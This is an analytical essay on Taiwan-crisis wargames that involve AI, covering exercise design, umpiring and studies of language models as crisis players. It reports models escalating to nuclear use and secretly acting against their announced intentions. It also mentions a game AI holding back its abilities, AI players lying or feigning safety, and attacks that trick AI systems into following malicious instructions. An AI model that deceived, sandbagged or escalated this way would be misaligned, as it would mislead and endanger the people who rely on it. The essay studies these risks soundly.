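The scenario begins in the summer of 2027 with China's largest-ever military exercise around Taiwan. Beijing avoids the word "blockade", but its ships effectively quarantine the island. The American side can't tell whether China is applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade. Intelligence analysts then report that Chinese hackers seem to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need in order to deploy. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem meant to preserve access for later.

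The members had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the private companies that run them. They also had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

Red Kraken, the AI agent that played Beijing, had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, ship-tracking systems, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five involved login credentials, misinformation, sensors, logistics software and attempts to trick AI systems into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

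CSIS describes three moves:

| Move | What the members defended | What Red Kraken did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of traditional infrastructure and AI-related systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running |
| 2 | The main transport hubs, but not some key commercial services | Attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, terminals and government customers |
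| 3 | A broad range of targets | Attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand, schedules cargo and chooses routes |

By the third move, Red Kraken had gone from stopping cargo to corrupting the information used to direct it. CSIS concluded that China could combine long-standing access to American networks, selective disruption and false data to slow a deployment while leaving the US government unsure what was happening. China would be trying to gain time, so it would not need to do lasting damage.

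A port delay of three to five days could matter a lot or very little. It would last only one or two turns in CSIS's invasion game, but China did better in some of the runs that delayed the American response. However, the American forces that fight first are already in Japan, on Guam or at sea, and cargo ships from California take a couple of weeks to cross the Pacific. A port closure would therefore hurt most if it came well before the invasion. An organiser could test this by applying the congressional exercise's port delays to American reinforcements in the invasion game.

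### How much of the result came from the rules

CSIS observed that every American choice revealed the members' priorities, and that Red Kraken then moved towards whatever they had left exposed. That is a sensible strategy for a real attacker, but the rules also rewarded it, because Red Kraken seems to have placed its tokens after the members placed theirs.

An invented example in which each side has 30 tokens shows how large this advantage can be. If the defenders put three on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs six to win any one of them and can take five. If the defenders put six on each traditional target and none on the others, the attacker can take all five undefended targets with 15 tokens and one traditional target with nine more. To be sure of holding the ports, the defenders would need to put 28 of their 30 tokens there.

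An attacker could work out these moves by hand, with no AI and no understanding of China. The exercise is therefore better evidence that ten targets are hard to defend with limited resources than that an AI opponent is unusually dangerous. A fairer test would have both sides place their tokens secretly and at the same time, because the agent would then sometimes waste tokens on well-defended ports.

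CSIS also says the exercise showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. It notes that Red Kraken's moves resembled those of Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon, two hacking groups that American officials and Microsoft have linked to the Chinese government. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent trained on past Chinese operations should produce similar moves whether or not Beijing would act the same way in a war.

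The published accounts describe how the members distributed their defences, but not what they decided about moving American forces. That was probably the hardest decision in the scenario, and the most useful one for someone studying a Taiwan crisis to know about.

### What the exercise can and can't say about AI

In the exercise, AI played Beijing, the scenario gave China a very capable model, and some of the American systems under attack used AI. An organiser should consider these separately because they raise different questions. For example, a port that relies on AI to schedule its cranes may be vulnerable to an attacker that has no AI.

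CSIS didn't compare China with and without Mythos-level AI, so the exercise can't show how much of the disruption the model caused. Volt Typhoon got into American communications, energy, transport and water systems years before Mythos existed. Advanced AI could speed up such attacks and let hackers attack more targets at once, as Defense One notes, but it could also help defenders find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit.

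CSIS could have separated these effects by running two more versions. In one, China would have as many tokens as the United States, to represent hackers working without a powerful model. In the other, China would have a third more tokens than the United States. Another version could give both sides extra tokens, because American defenders would presumably have advanced AI too. If the ports closed for about as long in every version, the AI would have made little difference.

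The players also can't tell from the term "Mythos-level" who is ahead. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in early April 2026, and McCaul said at the opening that China was three to five months behind in AI. On that estimate, China would have a similar model by September 2026 at the latest. By the summer of 2027, it would have had that model for most of a year, and American companies would have had time to build something better. If Mythos-level AI is the best that China has in the summer of 2027, China has fallen more than a year behind.

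Three days after the exercise, the House Committee on Homeland Security quoted McCaul as saying that China was "no longer months behind us" and that it was time to gain a decisive lead in the AI race. McCaul may be right, but the exercise provides no evidence for this, because players couldn't change the size of the lead and nobody tested a larger or smaller one.

After the game, McCaul also said that Taiwan was poorly prepared for a war, both militarily and against cyberattacks, and suggested considering cyber weapons for inclusion in American arms sales. He must have based his view of Taiwan's readiness largely on other information, because the only sides in the game were Washington and Beijing, and the targets were American.

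Some of CSIS's recommendations draw on the exercise more than others. Its advice to map the commercial software and cloud services that a military deployment depends on, and to keep manual procedures ready in case the software fails, fits what happened in the second and third moves. CSIS also wants Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats and to extend grants to state and local governments. These may be good policies, but an exercise with three moves against one agent can't show that they would work.

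The strongest recommendation is for government agencies to play many more games against AI agents, and for Congress to test draft laws the same way. CSIS built the agent, so it has an interest in the idea. CSIS suggests varying the amount of warning, the order of attacks, private companies' cooperation and the risk of escalation. These are useful variables, but the list omits the pace of AI development, so an agency that followed the advice closely would learn more about AI as a weapon but nothing about the race to develop it.

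### A cyber campaign against Taiwan itself

An exercise that became public in October 2026 examined Chinese cyberattacks as a way to pressure Taiwan. Its organisers concluded that the United States has to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Novinky's *USA nejsou připravené na čínské kyberútoky na Tchaj-wanu*, which appears to report on the same exercise, adds that the organisers thought the United States was better prepared for a Chinese military operation, though they considered one less likely.

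This is a different problem from the one that CSIS gave to Congress. Red Kraken attacked American ports to delay an army, which only makes sense if Beijing expects the army to come. A campaign against Taiwan's hospitals, banks or power supply could be China's whole plan. American forces might have no military targets, and the US president would have to decide how to respond to power cuts in another country.

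The organisers' conclusions concern cyberattacks in general rather than AI. But a campaign of this kind would suit a combined exercise well, because Taiwan's chip factories use the same electricity grid as everyone else. In CSIS's blockade runs, damage to the grid hurt chip production more than lost shipping did. If AI-assisted hackers could keep cutting the power for weeks, China might reduce the supply of chips to American AI developers without stopping any ships. Its use of AI in the Taiwan conflict would then also affect the outcome of the race to develop AI.

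It is uncertain whether hackers could keep the power off for weeks, because engineers can often restart equipment after a cyberattack, whereas bombs destroy transformers. A careful organiser would treat the length of the power cuts as an assumption and run the exercise with cuts of both a few days and a few months.

### The Hoover Institution's game

The congressional exercise was about AI in computer networks, while the Hoover Institution's game tests whether officials would let AI decide when to fire. The game's player briefing, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, sets the crisis in 2026.

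Chinese bombers enter Taiwan's air defence zone in unusually large numbers in April. In May the United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles, which would require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. China then rehearses what looks like an invasion, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts towards the strait.

Chinese coast guard ships order the Americans to leave. Boats from China's maritime militia, a force of civilian vessels that works with the navy, crowd around the warships, while Chinese fighters fly over them and lock on with their missile systems. An American destroyer with a fault affecting its steering tries to return to port. When a helicopter brings extra security personnel to the destroyer, the militia fires light weapons at it. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander decides not to fire back.

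The commander then asks for permission to use a new AI system that links all the ships' defences, tells friend from foe, chooses targets and decides which weapon to use. It has passed its tests, but no one has used it in a crisis. It can either leave the final decision to fire to a person or act alone. According to the briefing, letting it act alone would make the ships 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because they could engage targets faster.

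Only the president can approve the system's use. The players act as the senior officials who advise the president, including the deputy secretaries of defence and state, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the American commander for the Indo-Pacific. They have to say whether to use the system and how they want the crisis to end. Their plans cover the next seven days.

The president gives them three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis with China. Letting the system act alone helps protect lives and ships if an attack comes, but it could cause a disastrous escalation if the system mistakes a reckless fishing boat for an attacker.

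The briefing somewhat favours using the system. It says that the crews are overworked and existing defences are too slow, and it lists avoiding escalation last among the president's priorities. The commander, whose ships are in danger, has also already asked for the system, which makes it hard to refuse. An organiser could test how much this matters by reversing the order of the president's priorities for half the groups. If many more of those groups then insisted on human control, their advice would depend more on the president's instructions than on their trust in AI.

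Later in the game the AI system misfires, which tests players much better than a weapon that works perfectly would. Players who approved the system have to consider whether to switch it off and leave the ships with defences that were too slow the day before. They also have to persuade Beijing that the shots were an accident. A Chinese leader might well doubt this, since blaming the computer is a convenient excuse.

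The misfire is a scripted event, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. And all the roles in the briefing are American, so nobody answers for Beijing, as in RAND's "Day After" exercises. (Researchers have since had language models play the game too.)

The game gives players even less ability to affect the AI race than the congressional exercise did. They get one finished system, and their plan covers only seven days, so they have no time to improve it. China isn't given a matching system. An organiser could represent a larger or smaller American lead by changing the promised improvement, say to 10 percent in some groups and 50 percent in others. This would show whether officials take more risks with AI when it offers a bigger advantage, although they still couldn't affect the race.

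### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the same season in which the Hoover game's crisis begins, a real AI error unrelated to Taiwan brought American forces close to a confrontation with China. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military during the war between the United States and Iran about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began making plans in response.

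American forces prepared to intercept a ship and came close to boarding it because of a false report that an analyst had used AI to prepare. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). CNN's account of the incident relied on four anonymous sources who knew about it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

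News outlets that retold CNN's story assigned blame differently. The Straits Times writes that the analyst misidentified the cargo, while Raw Story blames a bad guess by the chatbot. Both may be true, since a person has to accept a chatbot's guess before it becomes an intelligence report. But they suggest different remedies. A more accurate model would help with the chatbot's guess, while the analyst's error calls for somebody to check the manifest before the report goes out.

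It is harder to say how close this came to war. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats the description of a report that "almost started a war". In The Intercept, Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The sources describe a boarding that nearly happened. A nuclear war would have required China to respond with force, the United States to respond in turn, and both to keep going when they could have stopped.

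That chain of events is conceivable, however. In CSIS's blockade game, a skirmish over a single convoy grew into a general war. A boarding in the Middle East would have given Beijing a grievance, and Washington would have had to explain an embarrassing mistake, but the two governments would have had several chances to stop escalating.

Biddle's other argument is more useful to a designer. The system was working under direct human supervision when an analyst asked it a question, and its answer became a reason to send armed forces towards a Chinese ship. Politicians and AI companies were worried about AI that might turn against people, but this system didn't disobey anyone or pursue a goal of its own.

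No published game seems to contain this whole sequence, although several contain parts of it. The Hoover game has the most important part, an American AI system whose mistake could start a fight with China. But that system is a weapon that the president has to approve, and everyone in the room knows it is AI. Asking a chatbot about a cargo list requires no such approval, and a commander who reads the resulting report may not know that AI helped write it.

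In the third move of the congressional exercise, Red Kraken deliberately corrupted the data that officials relied on. The false report about the ship also gave the American military bad information, but without an enemy attack. CSIS ran its exercise after that incident had happened but before the public knew about it. Players in RAND's "Day After" exercises argued about uncertain intelligence, but the scenarios RAND has described in detail are about what an AI system or a foreign government has done, not whether AI wrote the briefing.

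An organiser could easily add such a mistake to a Taiwan exercise. During a quarantine, the American team receives a one-page report that a Chinese freighter near Taiwan is carrying nuclear components. The report is wrong, but anyone who asks can see the original manifest. The organiser records whether the team asks before ordering the navy to act, and how long it takes. The organiser could also tell half the teams, in a line at the bottom of the page, that an analyst used AI. If those teams check more often, such a label might prevent some mistakes.

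Giving players five AI-assisted reports, one of them wrong, would be a better test than making every report false. If all the reports were false, players would soon learn to ignore them, which a real commander can't do. Including accurate reports would also show how much time a team loses by checking them.

### Giving the players a race as well

The congressional exercise needs only a small change to include AI development. Its tokens stand for limited resources, and cyber defence and AI research would both need computing power. The organiser could add an eleventh place to put tokens, called "next model".

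Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 20 tokens a move, and a side that has put 15 into its next model gets five extra tokens in every later move. If the American team invests five tokens in each of the first three moves, it has only 15 left for defence in each of those moves, but 25 from the fourth move onwards. It recovers the 15 tokens it invested by the end of the sixth move and is better off from the seventh.

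In a three-move exercise, then, a sensible team would never invest and would put everything into defending the ports. The organisers might wrongly conclude that officials don't care about the AI race during a crisis. Investing is worthwhile for its own sake only if the game lasts at least seven moves or the players believe that it might. The organisers could also measure each side's AI lead in months at the end, so that a team that saved the ports but lost its lead would have to account for the loss.

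The two sides should be able to interfere with each other's investment. If China wins the target for login credentials, for example, it might steal part of the American model and receive some of the tokens the Americans put into it. The members of Congress would then have had a reason to protect an AI company as well as a port, and would have had to decide which mattered more to the country that week.

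Data centres would make good targets for the same reason. An attack on one could shut down an AI system that is helping the military today and delay the model its owner is training for next year. The U.S. Naval War College's Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute plans to study data centres as targets in 2027 under the name "Data Center Warfare", according to the college's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame*. If the institute turns that research into a game, it should record what the destroyed computers were doing. Losing a centre that runs logistics software would hurt the American team in the next turn, whereas losing one that trains new models might not affect the war at all, but the United States could lose its lead a year later.

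## Who plays China, the companies and the AI, and who decides the outcome

Adding an AI race to a Taiwan exercise creates more roles to fill, and the choice of players can change the result as much as the rules do. People have to play Beijing, the AI companies and the AI systems, and an umpire has to judge what their decisions achieve.

### China, Taiwan and the companies

American organisers can rarely invite serving Chinese officials, so American specialists usually play China. These players may assume that China reasons as they would, an error called mirror imaging.

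A game at George Mason University in December 2023 shows how much can depend on the China team. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a version of the Hoover Institution's crisis scenario in which American staff played China against two American councils, one made up of people and the other of the language model GPT-4. The human council threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly recommended talks and defensive measures. China backed down against the human council, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast.

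Jaffer and Jones think the human council's aggressive signals made the difference. Americans decided what deterred Beijing in this game, and many Americans would expect firmness to work. A team with more experience of Chinese politics might have treated the escorts as a provocation. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge the risk of mirror imaging, and add that the China team was not fully separate from the human council's meetings, so it may have had a better idea of what the people would do than of what GPT-4 would do.

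An organiser can easily check for this bias before play starts. Two China teams with different backgrounds could read the same opening briefing in separate rooms and each write down their first decision. If one team starts a quarantine and the other waits, the choice of team has already changed the result.

Leaving out Taiwan makes a settlement look easier. Nobody at the Syracuse exercise could refuse Beijing's terms on Taiwan's behalf, whereas the Taiwanese citizens in CSIS's blockade game wouldn't discuss concessions at all. A Taiwan team isn't hard to add. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom simulation of the US–China trade war, held in late 2025, that had teams for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but none for a company.

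In exercises without company leaders, governments get computing power too easily. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, officials can recommend taking over a data centre without any chief executive threatening to sue. The industry players in RAND's chip exercise resisted hasty government action while chips were still being supplied. An official playing a chief executive may not think to raise that objection. If no executive is available, the organiser can at least give whoever plays the role something to lose, such as a customer who will leave if the company lends its chips to the Pentagon.

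### Language models in human roles

A language model could fill a role when no suitable person is available, as Red Kraken did for Beijing in the congressional exercise. It is doubtful that the model would behave like the person it replaces.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the fullest early comparison, used the Hoover scenario to compare 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It based its simulated players on the backgrounds of the first 107 experts. A single model wrote an entire team's discussion and chose among the game's 21 possible actions.

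GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the stronger models resembled the experts less. Even these totals overstate the resemblance. When the researchers added the president's priorities, including avoiding escalation, to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices, so these models would have been useless for comparing a cautious Chinese leader with a reckless one.

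The same model could also give very different advice each time it was asked. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five models for advice in their own words, rather than a choice from a menu of actions, 20 times per simulation. The researchers scored each pair of answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. When they tested the measure separately, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average and changing the meaning scored 0.37. They set 0.25 as the threshold for a difference in substance, and all five models gave answers that differed by at least that much. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the model's built-in randomness.

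In the Hoover comparison, GPT-4 was more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting, but at George Mason it was more cautious than the human council. Together, these studies don't support the claim that language models are more warlike than people. The two scenarios were closely related, but the researchers asked for decisions in different ways and compared GPT-4 with different people. The George Mason result also comes from a single game.

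All of these models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tested 12 somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's o1, and found a tendency to escalate similar to what researchers reported for five models in 2024. Two studies from early 2026 used more recent models.

Solopova and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four simulations, including the one with a Taiwan team. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models did little or no better than chance at matching the students' choices. The models also made more severe choices in the second round,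 although they mostly justified them in the language of cooperation and stability.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

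The game's design probably caused some of this behaviour. Every match ended with a winner, which gave models little reason to concede, and asking for both a public announcement and a secret action encouraged deception. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, and Gemini's explanations of its moves cited that reputation. A briefing that describes China's leader as reckless may likewise lead whoever plays China to act recklessly. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's move with a more extreme one, and a model chose the other itself.

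Deadlines had a particularly large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games without a deadline, usually because it showed restraint, but won six of the eight games with one. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its most extreme moves rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Even so, an organiser who uses a model to play China should hide the date of the last turn from it, as with human players.

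The nuclear crises resembled the Cold War rather than a dispute over Taiwan, and all the play was in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out. Its researchers are testing whether models show more restraint in other languages. An organiser who wants a model to play Beijing could try the same briefing in Chinese. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that models behave like real decision-makers or states, which seems right for now. Language models can reveal gaps in a game's rules and suggest moves that people might miss, but their choices are poor evidence of what Xi Jinping would do.

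### Playing an AI that is more capable than anyone in the room

The AI systems are harder to play than a foreign government. A retired diplomat can imitate a Chinese official reasonably well, but nobody can think of the plans a superintelligence would make, as Adler found when playing one.

A human who plays the AI with set goals, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise, can bargain, lie and make friends. Other players can misread the AI's goals, as the Western teams did when a well-intentioned AI held back its abilities. That misunderstanding would have been unlikely if a table of dice results had determined the AI's actions.

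The organiser can also give the person playing the AI some superhuman advantages. The player might see the other teams' secret orders, or change a move after seeing the replies. Several people could play the AI together and take twice as long over each turn. This imitates better information and faster thinking, but it doesn't produce ideas that nobody in the room could think of.

One way around this is to let the player name a goal without explaining how to reach it. For example, the AI's player might try to take secret control of a Chinese data centre, and the umpire might give the attempt a 70 percent chance of success. The player doesn't have to be as clever as the AI, but the umpire has to estimate how well an unknown plan by an unprecedented AI would work. People might have won "Optimal China" if the umpire had been the participant who found its AIs implausibly persuasive.

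Rules can also replace the AI's player, as with Intelligence Rising's safety roll. This is quick and treats every run alike, which helps when studying how governments behave. But the AI can't negotiate or pretend to be safe, so the players never have to decide whether to trust it.

A language model could answer every team at once, and separate copies could play each company's AI. It may also provide more detail about port software than anyone present could. But a current model would be playing a more capable successor, and because its developers have trained it to behave well, it may portray a power-hungry AI as too polite. The tests of models as players also suggest that small changes to the prompt could alter its behaviour.

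For a first combined exercise, the best choice is probably a human player with written goals and a language model as an adviser. The goals and any special advantages should stay the same across the runs being compared.

### Missiles have data, future AI does not

Fixed rules such as CSIS's for anti-ship missiles are based on a historical record. There is no record of an AI system disabling a country's missile force or persuading a government to surrender, so the umpire has to rely on judgement.

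In a combined game, that judgement can outweigh all the careful work on combat. Suppose the combat rules give a Chinese landing a 70 percent chance of success if China's missiles work, and 20 percent if an American AI has disabled them. (These numbers are invented.) An umpire who is sceptical about AI gives the cyberattack a 10 percent chance of working:

0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 70 = 65 percent

An umpire who expects much more of AI gives it 80 percent:

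0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 70 = 30 percent

The landing now probably fails, although the forces and the players' decisions are the same. Replacing the umpire changes the sceptic's result by 35 points, while lowering the 70 percent in the combat rules to 60 would change it by only nine.

Something similar may have happened in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues suspected that optimism about TSMC's Arizona factory had skewed the rulings on lost chips. The facilitators had also helped design the game and later interpreted the results, so any mistaken belief they held about AI or chips could have affected the rules, rulings and conclusions even if no one else shared it.

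In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) used AI models as umpires to measure how much the method of judging matters. The experiment replayed 378 actions from nine games about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. For each action, a player gave the odds of success and listed arguments for and against. A 20-sided die then decided whether the action worked. The replays kept the original die rolls, so only the umpire's ruling could change the result.

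In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success. The fixed rules turned that into a target of 9 and added 2 to the die roll. The roll was 10, for a total of 12, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not bound by those rules, set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had the same AI umpires judge all the actions again. The share of results that changed was 3 to 6 percent when the umpires started from the fixed rules and could adjust them, and 14 to 16 percent when they judged freely. Switching to another company's model changed only about three percentage points more of the results than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

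Those percentages add up over a game. If a combined exercise depends on ten free rulings about AI, and each has a 15 percent chance of coming out differently the next time, the chance that at least one changes is about 80 percent. With adjusted rules and a 3 to 6 percent chance each time, it is 26 to 46 percent. (This assumes that the rulings are independent.)

These changes can leave the overall success rate almost the same. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the 378 results produced by the fixed rules, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only whether the umpires were generous or strict would have noticed little, even though a single reversed ruling could decide who gets superintelligence first.

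Human umpires might vary more or less than this. The players' actions also came from a script, so nobody could react to a changed ruling. Epstein stresses that consistent rulings aren't necessarily accurate. A fixed rule that is too generous will be too generous every time. The players gave their actions a 58.5 percent chance of success on average, but the fixed rules raised that to 74.3 percent after counting arguments and resources.

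Still, the results favour a mixed approach. The organiser can use fixed rules for combat and write a starting rule for each important AI question, such as how much a stolen model speeds up a rival. The umpire may depart from a starting rule within set limits, but must record why.

For the few rulings that could decide the game, several umpires can estimate the odds separately, reveal their estimates together and use the median. Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer, recommends this method for high-level policy games and suggests recording how far apart the estimates were. However, the spread won't necessarily show which rulings are doubtful, since it didn't in Epstein's test.

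### Checking who played and who ruled

Readers of an after-action report should first look for a list of roles with each player's nationality and job. RAND's breakdown of the Robot Insurgency players is a good start, although it lacks nationalities. Readers can then check who made the decisions that changed the course of the game. If Taiwan accepted an ultimatum, for example, it matters whether a Taiwanese politician, an American analyst or the umpire made that decision.

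The report should also name the umpires and say whether they designed the game. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, argues that the umpire is the dominant player, so analysts should study umpires' behaviour as they study players'. Before a combined exercise begins, the organisers should ask the umpires when they expect superhuman AI and how much they think it could do in a war, then include the answers in the report alongside the combat rules.

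The organisers can check whether another umpire would have ruled the same way by asking someone with different views on AI to redo the few rulings that mattered most. This person should see what the original umpire knew at the time, but not the original ruling or how the game ended. If the two disagree about whether an AI cyberattack would work, the report should give both answers and explain how the war might have gone under each. It should also state how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One published finding that Epstein examined rested on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed each time an AI umpire judged the actions again.

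The July 2026 congressional exercise partly passes this last check. A fixed rule determined which targets Red Kraken won, so any umpire would have reached the same result. But CSIS estimated the port disruption at three to five days, and another umpire could reasonably have said one day or three weeks.

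## Judging what the results show

An exercise can show that a course of events is possible under the organisers' assumptions, and it can expose a gap in a plan. It can't be used to estimate how likely a war over Taiwan is, even with well-chosen players and consistent umpires.

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, contrasts a wargame with the calculations for a bridge. Engineers can trust their calculations because they have accepted formulas and know how strong their materials are. Nobody fully understands what decides a war, so every game omits things that matter, and its designers may not know which ones. Rubel calls the knowledge a game produces "indicative". It suggests possible causes and effects, but somebody still has to judge whether they apply to the real world.

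Gaps that a game exposes are more solid findings because people can check them outside the game. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster. That requirement existed whether or not the imaginary disaster was realistic. RAND's brochure *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a game RAND ran in 1961. The brochure promotes RAND's own work, but the two governments did lack such a line. The players in Robot Insurgency who wanted a back channel to Beijing identified a similar gap, and officials can check whether a suitable channel exists without running the game again.

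An exercise can reveal a problem without leading anyone to fix it. Breeze describes a Russian exercise in April 1914 that rehearsed an invasion of East Prussia. The officers playing Germany held one Russian army in place with a small force, then surrounded and destroyed the other. Four months later the Russians carried out much the same plan, the Germans responded in much the same way, and Russia suffered more than 120,000 casualties at Tannenberg.

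### What critics and defenders of wargames argue

In 1964, RAND analysts Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts they circulated through the internal mail, as *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts. Levine worried that players who had been through one plausible crisis would start to think of it as probable, and that people would cite game results as evidence when the results had no such value. He republished the exchange in 1991 because the issues still seemed relevant.

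Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended the method. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* quotes his best-known argument for it, that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent in another room can think of some of them. This is a good reason to run games, but it doesn't answer Levine's objection, because a surprising move may still be very unlikely.

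Perla and McGrady (2011) offer a different defence in *Why Wargaming Works*, arguing that players learn from a game much as they learn from real events, because they have to act and then deal with the consequences. Such practice can prepare leaders for a crisis that differs in its details from the one they played. Their main example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war.

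Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the war with Japan that nothing in it had surprised the Navy except the kamikaze attacks. As Breeze notes, Nimitz credited many people playing in many different ways, so his praise applies to two decades of games together and is little evidence of the value of any one of them. The Navy also ignored some of what it learned. Rubel writes that the games repeatedly showed the need for island bases on the way to the Philippines, but the Navy took years to abandon the idea of sailing there directly from Hawaii.

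Perla and McGrady accept that a vivid game can also teach false lessons. In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. The organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many, and the epidemic became almost unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress that he had "determined from our wargame" that the country was unprepared. He may well have been right, but much of the players' desperation came from one doubtful number. The assumed speed of AI progress could have the same effect in a combined exercise.

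They also warn about what organisers leave out to avoid embarrassment. A game about the Iraq war might include insurgents and power cuts but not American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which badly damaged the United States' reputation in the Arab world. American organisers of a combined exercise might similarly leave out an American AI company that lies to the president about its model.

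### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 took two years to prepare and involved more than 13,500 personnel. Paul Van Riper, the enemy commander, sank the American fleet by attacking from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, but the adjudicator refloated it. Van Riper then stepped down and called the exercise "rigged". In a memo that August, he wrote that the Americans were no longer facing a "thinking and adaptive enemy".

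The public waited more than two decades for the official account. Nate Jones requested the after-action report in 2013, while working at the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies reviewed it.

An umpire may have good reasons to reverse a result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers gamed their plan, and the umpires restored a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often treat as a sign of arrogance, because the bombers were of a type that rarely hit ships and had succeeded only through a very lucky roll of the dice. The planners' serious mistake was to ignore someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed their fleet near Midway. They didn't even send more aircraft to search the area.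 The American carriers did ambush the fleet, and Japan lost four carriers.

If the simulation in Millennium Challenge had given small boats impossible abilities, putting the ships back would have been as reasonable as the Japanese ruling. But the need for live training has no bearing on whether Van Riper's attack would have worked. The later restrictions on Van Riper also kept anyone from learning whether the Americans could have stopped a second attack.

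The first ten minutes are therefore decent evidence that an unconventional attack could ruin the American plan, but they don't show how often such an attack would succeed. The eventual American victory provides almost no evidence, because the organisers had taken away the enemy's best ways of winning.

Some claims about the exercise go further than this. Jones writes that its findings foreshadowed the challenges the United States faced in Iraq from 2003. Cheap weapons did cause serious trouble there, but mostly when insurgents used them on land, and a general warning about low-tech enemies would fit many wars. Breeze thinks policymakers were unwilling to learn anything from the game. Yet according to Jones, the report led to warnings inside the military about low-tech warfare, so some officials evidently took the defeat seriously.

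Rubel explains that umpires with wide discretion sometimes start from the situation the sponsor needs and work backwards to what must have happened. Organisers of a combined exercise will face the same temptation. Suppose the schedule calls for an American AI breakthrough in turn five, and in turn four the China team sabotages the data centre where the model is training. The umpire may rule that the sabotage failed only because the breakthrough has to happen in the next turn. That keeps the exercise going, but it isn't evidence that American data centres are secure.

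### What 6, 24 or 43 runs allow

Suppose no one uses nuclear weapons in six runs of an exercise. If the true chance in each run were 39 percent, six runs without nuclear use would still happen about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

If something never happens in six runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That upper limit falls to about 12 percent after 24 runs without the event and about 7 percent after 43. Getting it below 1 percent would take about 300 such runs.

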